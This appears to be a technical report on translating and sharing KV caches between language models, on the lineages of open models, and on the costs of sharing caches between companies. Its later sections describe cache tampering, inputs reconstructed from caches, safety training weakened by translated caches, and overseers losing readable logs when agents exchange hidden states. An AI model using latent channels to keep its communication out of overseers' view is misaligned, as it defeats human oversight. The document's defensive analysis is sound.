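The results varied widely. The table shows how much of its normal accuracy the receiver kept when it used a translated cache. The third column subtracts the score expected from guessing, and the last column is for GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark.

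| Sender and receiver | Average of five benchmarks | Above chance | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B to 32B | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| Qwen3 8B to 32B | 88% | 81% | 69% |
| Ministral 3 3B to 8B | 76% | 66% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 73% | 63% | 18% |
| Ministral 3 3B to 14B | 44% | 15% | 3% |
| Ministral 3 8B to 14B | 42% | 11% | 2% |

For the first pair, about an hour of fitting did nearly as much as shared ancestry could have. The averages overstate how well some of the other pairs did. The Llama receiver, for example, kept 94 percent of its accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text, but only 18 percent on GSM8K, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole solution.

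Replacing the linear map with a small neural network raised the two worst pairs from 59 and 68 percent to over 90, but this result is for HellaSwag alone. It is also hard to predict which maps will work. The maps from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B and from Ministral 3 3B to 8B fitted the calibration keys equally well. In the reverse direction, the smaller Ministral model kept 93 percent of its HellaSwag accuracy and the smaller Llama model kept 37 percent.

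Without a map, a model usually can't make use of a cache from a model of another size. In *Think Before You Speak*, Khare (2026) replaced the caches of Qwen3 models with caches of the same shape from Qwen3 models of a different size. On ARC-Challenge, which consists of four-choice science questions, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B did no better than guessing with each other's caches. But Qwen3-4B scored 83 percent with the 8B model's cache, compared with 87 percent with its own. The 8B model fell from 91 to 39 percent with the 4B model's cache.

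The 4B result may contradict the view that compatibility follows lineage. These two models are an exception if Alibaba pretrained them separately, but if it initialised one from parts of the other, they have a hidden common ancestor. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### When translation makes siblings worse

Tao and colleagues applied the ridge method to two DeepSeek updates, for which direct reuse was also possible. The scores are percentages of correct answers on the record-lookup task.

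| Update and text length | Direct reuse | Ridge map |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash to Flash-0731, 2,000 tokens | 96.4 | 92.2 |
| V4-Flash to Flash-0731, 16,000 tokens | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| V4-Flash to Flash-0731, 32,000 tokens | 31.3 | 40.1 |
| V4.1-Flash to Flash-1017, 256,000 tokens | 72.4 | 52.6 |
| V4.1-Flash to Flash-1017, 512,000 tokens | 61.5 | 40.1 |

The map helped V4-Flash's successor at 32,000 tokens but hurt it at two shorter lengths. For the V4.1 update, the map matched direct reuse up to 8,000 tokens but did about 20 points worse at the two longest lengths.

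These sibling models seem to share almost the same coordinates, so a map between them has little to correct, and one estimated from a limited sample of text probably adds errors. Those errors may matter little when a text contains a few dozen records, but much more when the receiver has to pick one record out of tens of thousands. Shared ancestry is therefore more useful here than an easily built translator, because it allows direct reuse, which adds no fitting error.

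### Bridges between families

Models from different families usually differ in tokenizer, number of layers and cache shape, so a bridge has to match tokens and layers before it can translate anything. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, pair each receiver token with the sender token that covers most of the same text. They match layers from the last one backwards. Both models read the input. A trained network, the fuser, then combines their caches and adds a correction to the receiver's own:

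$$C^{\text{new}}_n=C_n+F_n\left(C_n,\;C^{S}_{g(n)}\right),$$

where $C_n$ is the receiver's cache at layer $n$ and $g(n)$ is the matching sender layer. A learned gate can switch the correction off at any layer. The two language models stay frozen, and the fuser trained on 500,000 general instruction examples.

Cache-to-Cache was about 3 to 5 percent more accurate than having the sender write an analysis for the receiver, and 2.5 times as fast. But the receiver has already processed the input, so the sender's cache only has to supplement the receiver's own, which is much easier than replacing it.

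In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of another model's cache a receiver needs, with and without access to the question. They had one copy of Qwen3-4B send its cache to another after deleting part of it. When the receiver could also read the question, 10 of the cache's 288 key-value groups were enough for 88 percent accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 92 percent for the whole cache. When the receiver had only the cache, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups.

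Their own translator therefore learns to rebuild the receiver's entire cache. Each pairing of sender and receiver needs separate training, with 30,000 steps on that goal and another 2,000 on producing correct answers. When the receiver could not see the input, the translator beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 comparisons across six pairings of Qwen3 models. A Mistral-to-Qwen version also beat text, but only on the three benchmarks whose training questions Chen and colleagues had used for that pairing's original recipe, so its wider usefulness is less certain.

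The best results for replacing a cache across families come from Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*. Their system chooses among several small translators for each token. It is also trained to keep the receiver's later hidden states close to those the receiver's own cache would have produced. In translations among Llama-3.2 3B, Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 4B, receivers kept 95 percent of their normal accuracy on closed-choice questions.

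On questions with free-text answers, the receivers scored 121 percent of their usual F1. Part of this gain probably comes from learning the expected style of answer, since Llama's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.53 even when the sender was another copy of the same model and there was nothing to translate.

That same-model case also shows how much accuracy a poor translator can lose. Copying the cache would have preserved Llama's 67.4 percent accuracy exactly. The new translator achieved 66.6 percent, and a version of Cache-to-Cache achieved only 46.0 percent. Lee and colleagues trained that version themselves, and Cache-to-Cache might do better with its original training recipe.

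Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *XBRIDGE* that when a bridge between Llama and Qwen passed on only hidden states, the receiving model kept the general context but often lost names and numbers, and its F1 was about 30 percent. XBRIDGE therefore also sends the document's original tokens, converted to the receiving model's vocabulary. The bridge has 264 million trained parameters and trains in less than ten minutes on one processor.

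XBRIDGE averaged 63.2 F1 over seven tasks with Llama-3.1-8B as sender and Qwen2.5-7B as receiver, compared with 41.8 when Llama wrote a message. But XBRIDGE gives Qwen the whole document, so the fairer comparison is with Qwen reading that document as ordinary text, which scored 55.2. With the roles reversed, XBRIDGE beat the full text by only 0.7 points. Part of its advantage may come from training on examples from the same seven task domains. The receiver still has to process every token of the document, so XBRIDGE saves the time needed to write a message but not the receiver's prefill.

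A translated cache can replace prefill even when the two models differ much more in size. In *A Universal Context-Reuse Layer for Cross-Model KV Sharing*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) translated caches from Llama-3.1-70B for use by Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen scored 44.0 percent with the translated caches and 45.7 percent with its own. The delay fell from 899 to 138 milliseconds, not counting Llama's own prefill.

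Models clearly do not need common ancestry to exchange internal states, because a trained translator can succeed even when their formats differ greatly. Whether independently trained networks converge on similar representations is therefore a separate question. Common ancestry removes the need to train translators and avoids the losses that weaker translators cause.

### How many translators

A translator works in one direction, so giving every pair of $n$ models its own translators takes $n(n-1)$ of them, or 9,900 for 100 models. Khare gives this quadratic growth as a reason to avoid trained translators altogether. If the 100 models fall into four lineages, and one translator per direction serves all the models in a pair of lineages, the number drops to $4\times 3=12$.

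The figure of 12 translators is correct only if each of the four brands is a single lineage. If each brand had five separately pretrained sizes, there would be 20 lineages, which would need 380 translators. The figure of 12 also assumes that a translator trained on one model's caches works just as well on those of other models in the same lineage.

Shi and colleagues came close to testing this assumption with KVPacket, one of the repair methods in their benchmark. KVPacket places a few trained vectors around each cached block of text so that the receiver can use blocks encoded separately. Like a translator between model families, it is trained on caches from a particular sender, but here the sender and receiver are the same model.

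When a sibling or the base model wrote the caches instead, KVPacket's F1 fell significantly in 12 of 18 tests. The worst loss was 0.146, and the average was 0.039, about five times the loss with position alignment alone. Evidently, the sender's caches were still usable and the main problem was that the adapter had become too specialised.

Retraining the adapter on the new sender's caches closed the gap and took about 20 GPU-hours per sender with Qwen3-8B as the receiver. Shi and colleagues also tried swapping adapters between relatives, using the one trained on the base model's caches for DeepSeek's sibling and vice versa, but this recovered only part of the loss.

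Not every trained method is this fragile. Block-Attention, which fine-tunes the receiver to read separate blocks, lost less than 0.01 F1 on average when the sender changed. A translator trained on caches from several siblings at once might also transfer better than KVPacket did. Until someone tests this, the number of translators needed could fall anywhere in a wide range. The table is based on 25 models in each of four lineages and applies KVPacket's 20 GPU-hours to every translator. Its totals are only a rough guide because training compute differs so much between methods.

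| What one translator can serve | Translators | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One sender and one receiver, including siblings | 9,900 | 198,000 |
| One sender and one receiver, with direct reuse between siblings | 7,500 | 150,000 |
| One sender and a whole receiving lineage | 300 | 6,000 |
| A whole lineage at both ends | 12 | 240 |

KVPacket's result is evidence against the last row, since its adapter did not transfer well from one sender to a related one. It does not settle the third row, because Shi and colleagues did not move a trained adapter between receivers. If translators turn out to be specific to both sender and receiver, shared ancestry removes only the 2,400 translators between siblings, about a quarter of the work.

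Another way to reduce the number of translators is to use a common intermediate format, with one translator into it and one out of it for each model. A hundred models would then need 200 translators, whatever their ancestry. But in the comparison by Lee and colleagues, the method built on a shared format did worst. When Llama sent the cache, accuracy was 0 percent with Llama as the receiver, 14 percent with Gemma and 36 percent with Qwen. With their own caches, the three models reached 67, 43 and 72 percent.

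If every pair of models has a translator in each direction, replacing one of the 100 models also means retraining 198 translators, which would take roughly 4,000 GPU-hours at KVPacket's rate. If models are updated as often as DeepSeek's, an operator might have to do this several times a year for each model.

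## How concentrated the ancestry of open models is

The estimate of 12 translators depended on 100 models falling into only four lineages, which is a strong form of the second claim, that a few base models account for most derivatives. The claim holds for brands, since developers now build most new derivatives on Qwen models, but it looks much weaker for individual base models.

### Shares of new derivatives

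In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) followed about 1,500 open language models released since ChatGPT. They counted the Hugging Face uploads whose "base_model" field named one of these models. They excluded uploads with five or fewer lifetime downloads, as well as copies repackaged in formats such as GGUF and MLX, which let people run a model on their own computer.

Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. Meta's peaked at 44 percent in August 2024, then fell to 11 percent. The French company Mistral led before either of them, with 57 percent in December 2023.

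The 69 percent figure comes from the month in which Alibaba released Qwen3.5, so it may be unusually high. For May 2025 to March 2026, Lambert and Brand put Qwen's share at 40 percent or more and growing slowly, with Meta and Google at about 10 percent each. Spam can also distort a single month's figure. Qwen's share jumped in June 2024, mostly because of spam uploads that passed the download filter.

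*8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from Lambert's publication Interconnects, describes a dramatic increase in the number of developers releasing open models in 2025. But over the same period, fine-tuning became more concentrated on Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek models.

The method uses declared parents, which only approximate ancestry. A Hugging Face listing from August 2026 includes a LoRA adapter for coding whose declared parent is a community edit of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The adapter belongs to Llama's lineage, but the ATOM count would miss it unless the edited model was on the tracked list. The count would also credit a derivative of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to DeepSeek rather than Llama. This second error must be small at present, because Chinese developers together had 70 percent of new derivatives in February 2026, and Qwen accounted for all but about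 one percentage point of that.

### 151,448 derivatives or 300,000

In August 2026, Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that developers had made more than 300,000 derivatives of its models. Hugging Face had just published a much lower count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, compared with 82,506 for Google, in a report quoted by Constellation Research. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's, which puts Meta at about 58,000.

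A looser definition could explain most of the gap. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March, but more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. If the same ratio held in August, the looser count would have been about 268,000. Some of the rest may be on ModelScope, Alibaba's distribution platform. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* notes that Hugging Face's figures exclude activity on other platforms.

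Part of the difference may come from intermediaries. Unsloth, the third-largest source of derivatives in Hugging Face's August report, re-uploads other developers' models in compressed or ready-to-train versions. If someone fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model and names that copy as the parent, a count of direct parents lists the new model under Unsloth rather than Qwen.

Even the lower figure includes many models that nobody trained further. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), the Hub had 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, only 54 of them from Qwen itself. If Hugging Face counted them all, they made up about 19 percent of the 151,448. These copies are very close relatives in terms of latent compatibility, because ordinary quantization keeps the coordinates. But their number is weak evidence of how many developers have built something of their own on Qwen.

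The two datasets also cover different periods. Hugging Face counts all derivatives uploaded so far, and Qwen leads Meta there by 2.6 to 1. Lambert and Brand count each month's new derivatives, and by February 2026 Qwen led Meta by more than 6 to 1 on that measure. Google does much better in Hugging Face's total, perhaps because the total includes derivatives of Google's older models for classification and search.

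The number of Qwen derivatives has continued to grow since August. 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's autumn report, puts it at more than 170,000 at the end of November. That is an increase of at least 170 a day, close to the 180 to 210 a day that Hugging Face reported for the first seven months of the year.

Some of the companies building on Qwen and other Chinese models could pretrain their own. Most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters released in those seven months were based on Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, another account of the August report. This count, too, includes quantized copies and format conversions, many uploaded by the chipmaker AMD.

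### From a shared brand to a shared lineage

Suppose someone picks two new derivatives at random. If brand $b$ has a share $s_b$ of all new derivatives, the chance that both belong to the same brand is the sum of the squared shares:

$$P(\text{same brand})=\sum_b s_b^2 .$$

With the February 2026 shares, Qwen contributes $0.69^2=0.476$ and Meta $0.11^2=0.012$, for a total of about 49 percent. The other brands add little to this total. Google's share of around 10 percent, for example, would add about one percentage point.

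Two Qwen derivatives are siblings only if they also descend from the same base model. If $w_{b,k}$ is the share of brand $b$'s derivatives that come from base model $k$, then

$$P(\text{same lineage})=\sum_b s_b^2\sum_k w_{b,k}^2 .$$

If Qwen's derivatives came equally from ten base models, the inner sum would be $10\times 0.1^2=0.1$. The chance that both derivatives belong to the same Qwen lineage would then be 4.8 percent, a tenth of the chance that both are Qwen models.

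Downloads per checkpoint are the closest available substitute for actual derivative counts. Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes as of May 2026. Qwen models hold 27 of the 70 places. They have 1.3 billion downloads in total, and the most popular, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, accounts for only 16 percent. Treating each of the 27 as a separate lineage gives an inner sum of 0.080, about the same as for 12 or 13 equally popular models.

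That overstates the number of lineages, because the list includes models that share an ancestor, such as Qwen2.5-0.5B and its Instruct and Coder versions. Grouping the 27 models by generation and approximate size leaves 17 groups and raises the inner sum to 0.112, equivalent to about nine equal lineages. This grouping assumes that Alibaba built each vision model on the text model closest in size.

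| Assumption about Qwen's derivatives | Same Qwen lineage, if Qwen's share is 69% | Same, if its share is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| All from one base model | 48% | 16% |
| Half from one base model, half spread over ten others | 13% | 4.4% |
| Spread like downloads, grouped by generation and size | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| Spread equally over ten base models | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| Spread like downloads, with every checkpoint separate | 3.8% | 1.3% |

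Judging by downloads, the guess of ten equal base models is about right. Downloads are an imperfect measure, because automated software tests repeatedly fetch small models. The lists also leave out less popular models, which makes Qwen look more concentrated than it is. But lifetime downloads combine several generations, and developers in any one month probably favour the newest. If so, that month's derivatives are more concentrated than lifetime downloads.

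If a company knows only that its product and a partner's both "run on Qwen," there is therefore roughly an 8 to 11 percent chance that the two are siblings. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* similarly describes Qwen's influence as spread over many versions that developers reuse for different purposes.

Products that use models of similar size are more likely to share a lineage. Developers usually need a model that fits their processor, and each size class has only a few popular choices. The 7-to-9-billion-parameter class accounts for a third of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and its ten most downloaded models come from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. Two random downloads from that list have a 15 percent chance of sharing a lineage if each numbered release and each vision model counts as its own lineage. The chance is 26 percent if Llama 3.0 and 3.1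 share an ancestor, as the weight transfers suggest, and if the same is true of Mistral's two releases and of Qwen2.5's text and vision models.

Among models above 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek had 47 percent of downloads, so two random downloads of models this large would both be DeepSeek models 22 percent of the time. Most of DeepSeek's popular large models probably descend from DeepSeek-V3-Base.

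### What the family trees look like

Laufer and colleagues provide a check that doesn't rely on downloads. They treat each separately released size as the root of its own family tree, so Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B are in different trees. They found 191,072 fine-tuning links between a parent and a child, and about 119.8 million pairs of fine-tuned models with the same direct parent. Those pairs make up only 0.7 percent of the roughly 18.3 billion possible pairs among the 191,072 children.

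That is lower than the Qwen estimates because the study covers image, speech and other models as well as language models, and because it ended in 2025. It also counts only direct parents, so a model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B and another fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would not count as a pair, although they share a lineage.

The trees are mostly wide and shallow. About 21 percent of the fine-tuned models have a recorded grandparent and about 6 percent a great-grandparent, though a few chains run to nearly 40 generations. Shallow trees favour compatibility because models have fewer generations in which to drift from their shared ancestor.

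The sibling pairs come overwhelmingly from a few very large families. Laufer and colleagues also counted about 193 billion sets of three siblings. A parent with $n$ children has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ triples, or $(n-2)/3$ triples per pair. Across the whole dataset, that ratio is 1,611, so a randomly chosen sibling pair belongs, on average, to a family of about 4,800 children. Ten families of that size would contain about as many sibling pairs as the whole dataset.

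Merging models from different trees connects those trees, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that nearly all models might one day belong to a single connected network. Merges are still rare, however, and connecting two trees would not make their other models compatible, since only the merged model has weights from both.

### Why developers choose the same models

The simplest explanation for Qwen's lead is that it offers a suitable model to more developers than its competitors do. Models below 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads in the ATOM data, and Qwen has the largest share of those downloads, at 44 percent. The Qwen3 generation alone has 66 models. In its August report, Hugging Face also credits Qwen's frequent releases and its Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification with few conditions.

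Other licences have more conditions. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and it restricts some uses. In the trees that Laufer and colleagues studied, 15 percent of derivatives had a different licence from their parent, and most of the changes were from restrictive terms to permissive ones. Some of these changes may violate the original licence, but they suggest that many developers want fewer restrictions, which would favour base models with permissive licences.

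Economists would also look for network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. A popular base model attracts tutorials, tested training settings, compressed copies and adapters, all of which make it easier for the next developer to use. In a simple model, a developer values base model $i$ at

$$U_i=q_i+b\,n_i-c_i ,$$

where $q_i$ is its quality for the task, $n_i$ is the share of other developers who use it, $b$ is the strength of the network effect, and $c_i$ is the cost of switching to it. The cost is zero for the model the developer already uses. A developer moves from an established model A to a newcomer B only if

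$$q_B-q_A> b\,(n_A-n_B)+c_B .$$

For example, A might have a 57 percent share and B a 1 percent share. If $b$ is 10 and $c_B$ is 2, B must be 7.6 points better than A before any developer switches. If $b$ is 1 and $c_B$ is 0.5, a lead of 1.1 points is enough. In the first case developers are locked in, and they may stay with A long after a better model appears.

### Testing lock-in against the record

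Lock-in was too weak to keep Mistral or Llama in front. Mistral's share peaked in December 2023, and Meta's peaked eight months later. The September 2024 release of Qwen2.5, which Lambert and Brand call pivotal, is a better starting point for Qwen's lead than June 2024, the date *The ATOM Report* gives, because that month's data include the spam. By early 2026, the combined share of European developers, including Mistral, had fallen to 4 percent of new derivatives.

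Switching base models is probably easy because each new derivative tends to be a new project. Developers can reuse their training examples and tests with a different base model, and they have to repeat most of the training run anyway when a new generation comes out. Much of the software also supports several brands. Unsloth, for instance, publishes versions of both Llama and Qwen models. The network effects from such tools strengthen Hugging Face and its file formats more than any one brand.

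There are some signs that developers keep using older models. Llama and Gemma each still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives through a year in which Meta and Google released few models. Finished software seems to switch models more slowly than new projects do. In Hugging Face's August report, 13 of the 25 most downloaded repositories dated from 2022, and none from 2026. These are mostly small tools rather than chat models. The most familiar example, a model that turns sentences into vectors for search, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months.

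Network effects are hard to tell apart from quality in these data. If every developer tested the available models and chose the best one of the right size, most would end up with the same few models even if nobody cared what the others used. Lambert and Brand similarly think that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption. Both explanations fit Qwen's rise, and the rapid turnover shows only that any network effects were too weak to protect the previous leader.

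The internal format changes even faster than the brand. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, Qwen3 in April 2025, Qwen3.5 in February 2026 and Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026. Sweeney's comparison of Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B shows that a new generation can have entirely different coordinates. If the same was true of the later generations, developers who stayed with Qwen changed formats every six to ten months. According to Hugging Face's spring report, community engagement with a new model peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average. The ten largest trees in the study by Laufer and colleagues also grew quickly and then levelled off.

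Older generations remain in use, which adds to the number of formats. Among the 27 Qwen models on the download lists, Qwen2.5 still accounted for 53 percent of lifetime downloads in May 2026 and Qwen3 for 45 percent.

Developers may therefore have become more concentrated by brand but less by lineage. The next table covers only the leading brand in each period.

| Month | Leading brand and share | Both derivatives from that brand | Equal lineages assumed | Both from the same lineage |
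|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Mistral, 57% | 32% | 2 | 16% |
| August 2024 | Llama, 44% | 19% | 2 to 4 | 5 to 10% |
| February 2026 | Qwen, 69% | 48% | 9 to 12 | 4 to 5% |

Lambert and Brand attribute Mistral's peak to two models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral, so the first row is calculated as if they were equally popular. The Llama row is based on later downloads of models available by August 2024, and its range depends on whether Llama 3.0 and 3.1 count as one lineage. These estimates are rough, but it is fairly clear that Mistral 7B came closer to being a common standard at the end of 2023 than any single Qwen model does now.

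Developers do not yet choose a base model because its descendants can exchange internal states, so $b$ does not include that benefit. If agents began to exchange caches widely, developers would benefit directly from choosing the same base model as their partners. They would then probably have more reason to settle on a single checkpoint, and more to lose by leaving it.

The leader could change again. The autumn figures reported by 凤凰网科技 include 2.44 million downloads for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and 1.25 million for Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B, which has an Apache licence. TNW reports that the Chinese government has considered limiting foreign access to the country's best models. If it did so, existing copies of Qwen would still work, but developers outside China might have to build on something else.

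### What public counts leave out

These counts exclude any model that a company fine-tunes from Llama on its own servers and never uploads. If the company keeps a local copy of the base model, a deployment on thousands of machines may count as a single download. The counts also exclude closed models, and an outsider cannot look up whether one of them began as an open model.

The counts also give an abandoned experiment the same weight as a widely used product. In August 2026, 85.6 percent of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5 percent of the repositories received 99.2 percent of all downloads. Two derivatives chosen at random are therefore a poor model of two agents that might interact in practice.

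Figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, come closer to measuring actual use. *The ATOM Report* gives each developer's share of the text processed by the ten most-used open models each month. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31 percent and the phone maker Xiaomi had 27 percent, although both have far fewer derivatives than Qwen. Xiaomi's share came from MiMo-V2-Flash, a model released the month before.

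By this measure, in about 17 percent of random pairs of texts, both texts came from the same one of these two developers. Each developer's share came from a few flagship models, so in many of those pairs the same weights would have produced both texts. Agents that use open models through such services may therefore be compatible more often because they run the same model than because they run sibling models.

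## What agents with different owners would need to exchange internal states

Two agents built on the same base model, or even on identical weights, cannot exchange internal states until their owners arrange it. Suppose a shipping company's agent has read a 40,000-token contract, and an insurer's agent has to answer questions about it. The shipper runs Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the insurer runs its own fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, so the two models share a base model. Normally the shipper would send the contract as text, and the insurer's model would run its own prefill. The shipper could instead send its model's KV cache, so that the insurer's model can start with the questions.

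### What has to match

The companies would have to agree on more than the base model.

| What must match | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | The numbers mean something else, even if brand and shape are the same |
| Tokenizer | Cache entries no longer correspond to the receiver's tokens |
| Position encoding | The receiver looks for keys at the wrong angles, for example after one company adapts its model to longer texts |
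| Layer layout | Entries end up in the wrong layers or heads |
| Numerical precision | Software misreads the numbers, or rounding changes the answers |
| Chat template | The cached text contains turn markers that the receiver never saw in training |

Even rounding the numbers in a cache can change what a model writes. In *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, Zhang (2026) stored the cache of a 692-token text at 8 bits per number instead of 16. When Qwen3-4B continued the text from this smaller cache, only 16 of the next 32 tokens matched the original continuation. Both continuations were fluent, so the change may have been harmless.

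Each cache entry also depends on all the text before it, so if the shipper's agent read the contract after a system prompt, the contract's entries reflect that prompt. The shipper could process the contract again with nothing in front of it, but running one prefill to save the insurer another makes sense only if several companies need the same contract. The insurer would also have to put its own system prompt after the contract, whereas chat templates usually put it first.

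### What each company has to permit

An agent can send a cache only if it has access to one. VectorArc's *Agent Vector Protocol (AVP)* is an open specification, with accompanying software, for sending caches and hidden states between agents. It requires models that users run on their own processors because, according to *AVP*, cloud interfaces do not expose these states. An agent that uses its model through an ordinary commercial interface therefore cannot use the protocol, even if its model comes from the same lineage as the receiver's.

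The insurer has to let another company's numbers into its model's attention layers. Liu recommends treating such a channel as an "untrusted binary interface". The receiver should check where the data came from and whether anyone has changed it, and switch back to text if a check fails. Without these checks, old data or data from another user's session could affect later answers and leave no readable trace.

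### Five gigabytes to save four seconds

Llama-3.1-8B stores 128 KiB of keys and values per token, so the contract's cache takes up about 5.2 gigabytes. At roughly four bytes per token, its text takes up 160 kilobytes, about 33,000 times less.

By Liu's break-even rule, sending a cache of size $S$ over a link of bandwidth $B$ saves time only if

$$\frac{S}{B}<T_{\text{prefill}}-T_{\text{other}} .$$

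Here $T_{\text{prefill}}$ is the time the receiver would have spent on prefill, and $T_{\text{other}}$ is the time to set up the transfer, translate the cache if necessary and load it. In DroidSpeak's example, which used the same model and text length on one A100 processor, prefill took 4 seconds and starting from a finished cache took 0.08 seconds. If set-up and translation take no time, the link has to carry at least 10.7 gigabits per second.

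| Link speed | Send the cache and load it | Send the text and run prefill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 42.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 10 gigabits per second | 4.3 s | 4.0 s |
| 100 gigabits per second | 0.5 s | 4.0 s |

The fastest link is realistic inside a data centre but not between most companies' offices. The comparison also assumes the insurer's model can use the whole cache. Sibling models that must recompute some layers to preserve accuracy save less time.

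Newer model designs need much less bandwidth. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, divides the size of a cache by the time prefill takes to produce it. The result is the link speed at which sending the cache takes as long as computing it. For a 32,000-token text on eight H200 processors, that speed was 60 gigabits per second for MiniMax-M2.5 and 33 for Qwen3-235B, but only 8 for Qwen3.5-397B. In Qwen3.5, three-quarters of the layers keep a fixed-size memory, so only the remaining quarter add to the cache as the text grows. Moonshot's case study used a similar design to send caches between data centres over ordinary Ethernet. Throughput rose by 54 percent, or about 15 percent at equal cost, but one company controlled both ends.

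Bandwidth also costs money. Zhang uses a price of 9 cents per gigabyte for data leaving a cloud provider, at which sending the contract's cache would cost 47 cents. If an A100 rents for $2 an hour, the insurer's four seconds of prefill cost about a fifth of a cent. In Zhang's own example, sending costs only 2.6 times as much as the prefill it replaces. But Zhang values prefill at about $5 per million tokens, which seems high for the 4-billion-parameter model that produced the cache.

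Zhang therefore proposes leaving the cache with a hosting provider and charging other agents to use it. In tests with Qwen3-4B on a laptop chip, one step from a stored cache took 9 to 50 times less computation than a full prefill, with the largest saving for the longest text. Such a service could work well for a popular document, but both companies would have to run their models with the same provider. Zhang's rules also require the software to reject any cache from a different model or precision, so sibling models could not use each other's caches unless the provider relaxed those rules.

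Agents can also send much less than a full cache. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) compressed one agent's plan into as few as eight hidden-state vectors while keeping performance competitive. At Llama-3.1-8B's width, eight vectors take up 64 KiB, half as much as the cache of a single token. However, the plans were for household tasks in a text-based simulation, and a plan is much shorter than a contract. The receiver also needs training to read the vectors, but a trained Llama model could use messages from a Qwen model, so a shared ancestor matters much less for this kind of message.

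### Privacy, tampering and verification

A cache can reveal the text it came from. In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) reconstructed users' inputs from caches, assuming an attacker who has both the cache and the weights of the underlying foundation model. Anyone can download those weights if the model is open, so the more widely companies share a base model, the more people can read an intercepted cache. Luo and colleagues report that operators still almost always store and move caches unencrypted, because encrypting gigabytes of data would slow the service too much. The review *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) found that security research from five venues agreed that caches leak their contents.

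Existing defences are partial. Luo and colleagues scramble the cache reversibly, which added less than one percent to the delay in most of their tests. This protects the cache from outsiders but not from the intended receiver, which has to be able to use it. *LCGuard* (2026) instead transforms caches before sending them, to limit how much private information anyone can recover. In the contract example, the insurer is supposed to see the contract, but the cache could also reveal anything else the shipper's agent has read, such as instructions on how far to negotiate. A company should probably assume that sending a cache discloses all the text behind it.

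*CachePrune* (2026) warns that sharing caches between users who do not trust each other can expose their prompts, and this risk remains when a common host keeps the cache. The simplest defence is to confine each cache to one user's session, but that would prevent agents with different owners from sharing caches.

Someone could also alter the cache before the insurer uses it. In *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026), specialist agents send a coordinator a short readable message together with a full cache. An attacker can replace the cache while the message still looks normal. To detect this, Brito and Baquero attach a code, computed with a secret key, that covers the sender, session, model, message and a short fingerprint (digest) of the cache. The check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones.

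This safeguard can't stop a dishonest sender, who can produce a valid code for a harmful cache. It also relies on a key that the sender and receiver share, so in a dispute neither company could prove which of them made the cache. An ordinary digital signature would prove who made it, but a dishonest sender could still sign a harmful cache.

*KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) hides a secret pattern in the cache, and the pattern changes if someone tampers with the cached numbers. In one test, the method verified all 1,500 handoffs with no false alarms. But it assumes a single operator who holds the master secret and has full access to every agent, and two independent companies have no such operator.

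The insurer could verify the cache by computing its own from the text, but then it would save no time. Spot checks take less computation. If the insurer has the shipper's exact weights, it can accept the entries before a chosen passage, compute the passage's entries from them, and compare the results with what the shipper sent. Checking five of a hundred passages takes very roughly five percent of the computation of a full prefill, but has only a five percent chance of finding a change confined to one passage. The insurer can't run these checks if the shipper keeps its model's weights private.

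A correct cache can still be unsafe to use. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's safety training works less well when the model receives a translated cache from another model instead of reading the text itself. The paper did not test direct reuse of a cache between sibling models, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

### What human overseers lose

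When agents write to each other, their messages also serve as a log. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this text, which people can read and verify, with hidden states, whose individual numbers have no obvious meaning to a human.

How much overseers lose depends on what the agents send. When the agents send a cache of the contract, the contract still exists as text, and a model with fixed weights produces the same cache from it, apart from small rounding differences. The shipper can log the 160 kilobytes of text and the model version, and an auditor can use them to rebuild the 5.2-gigabyte cache later.

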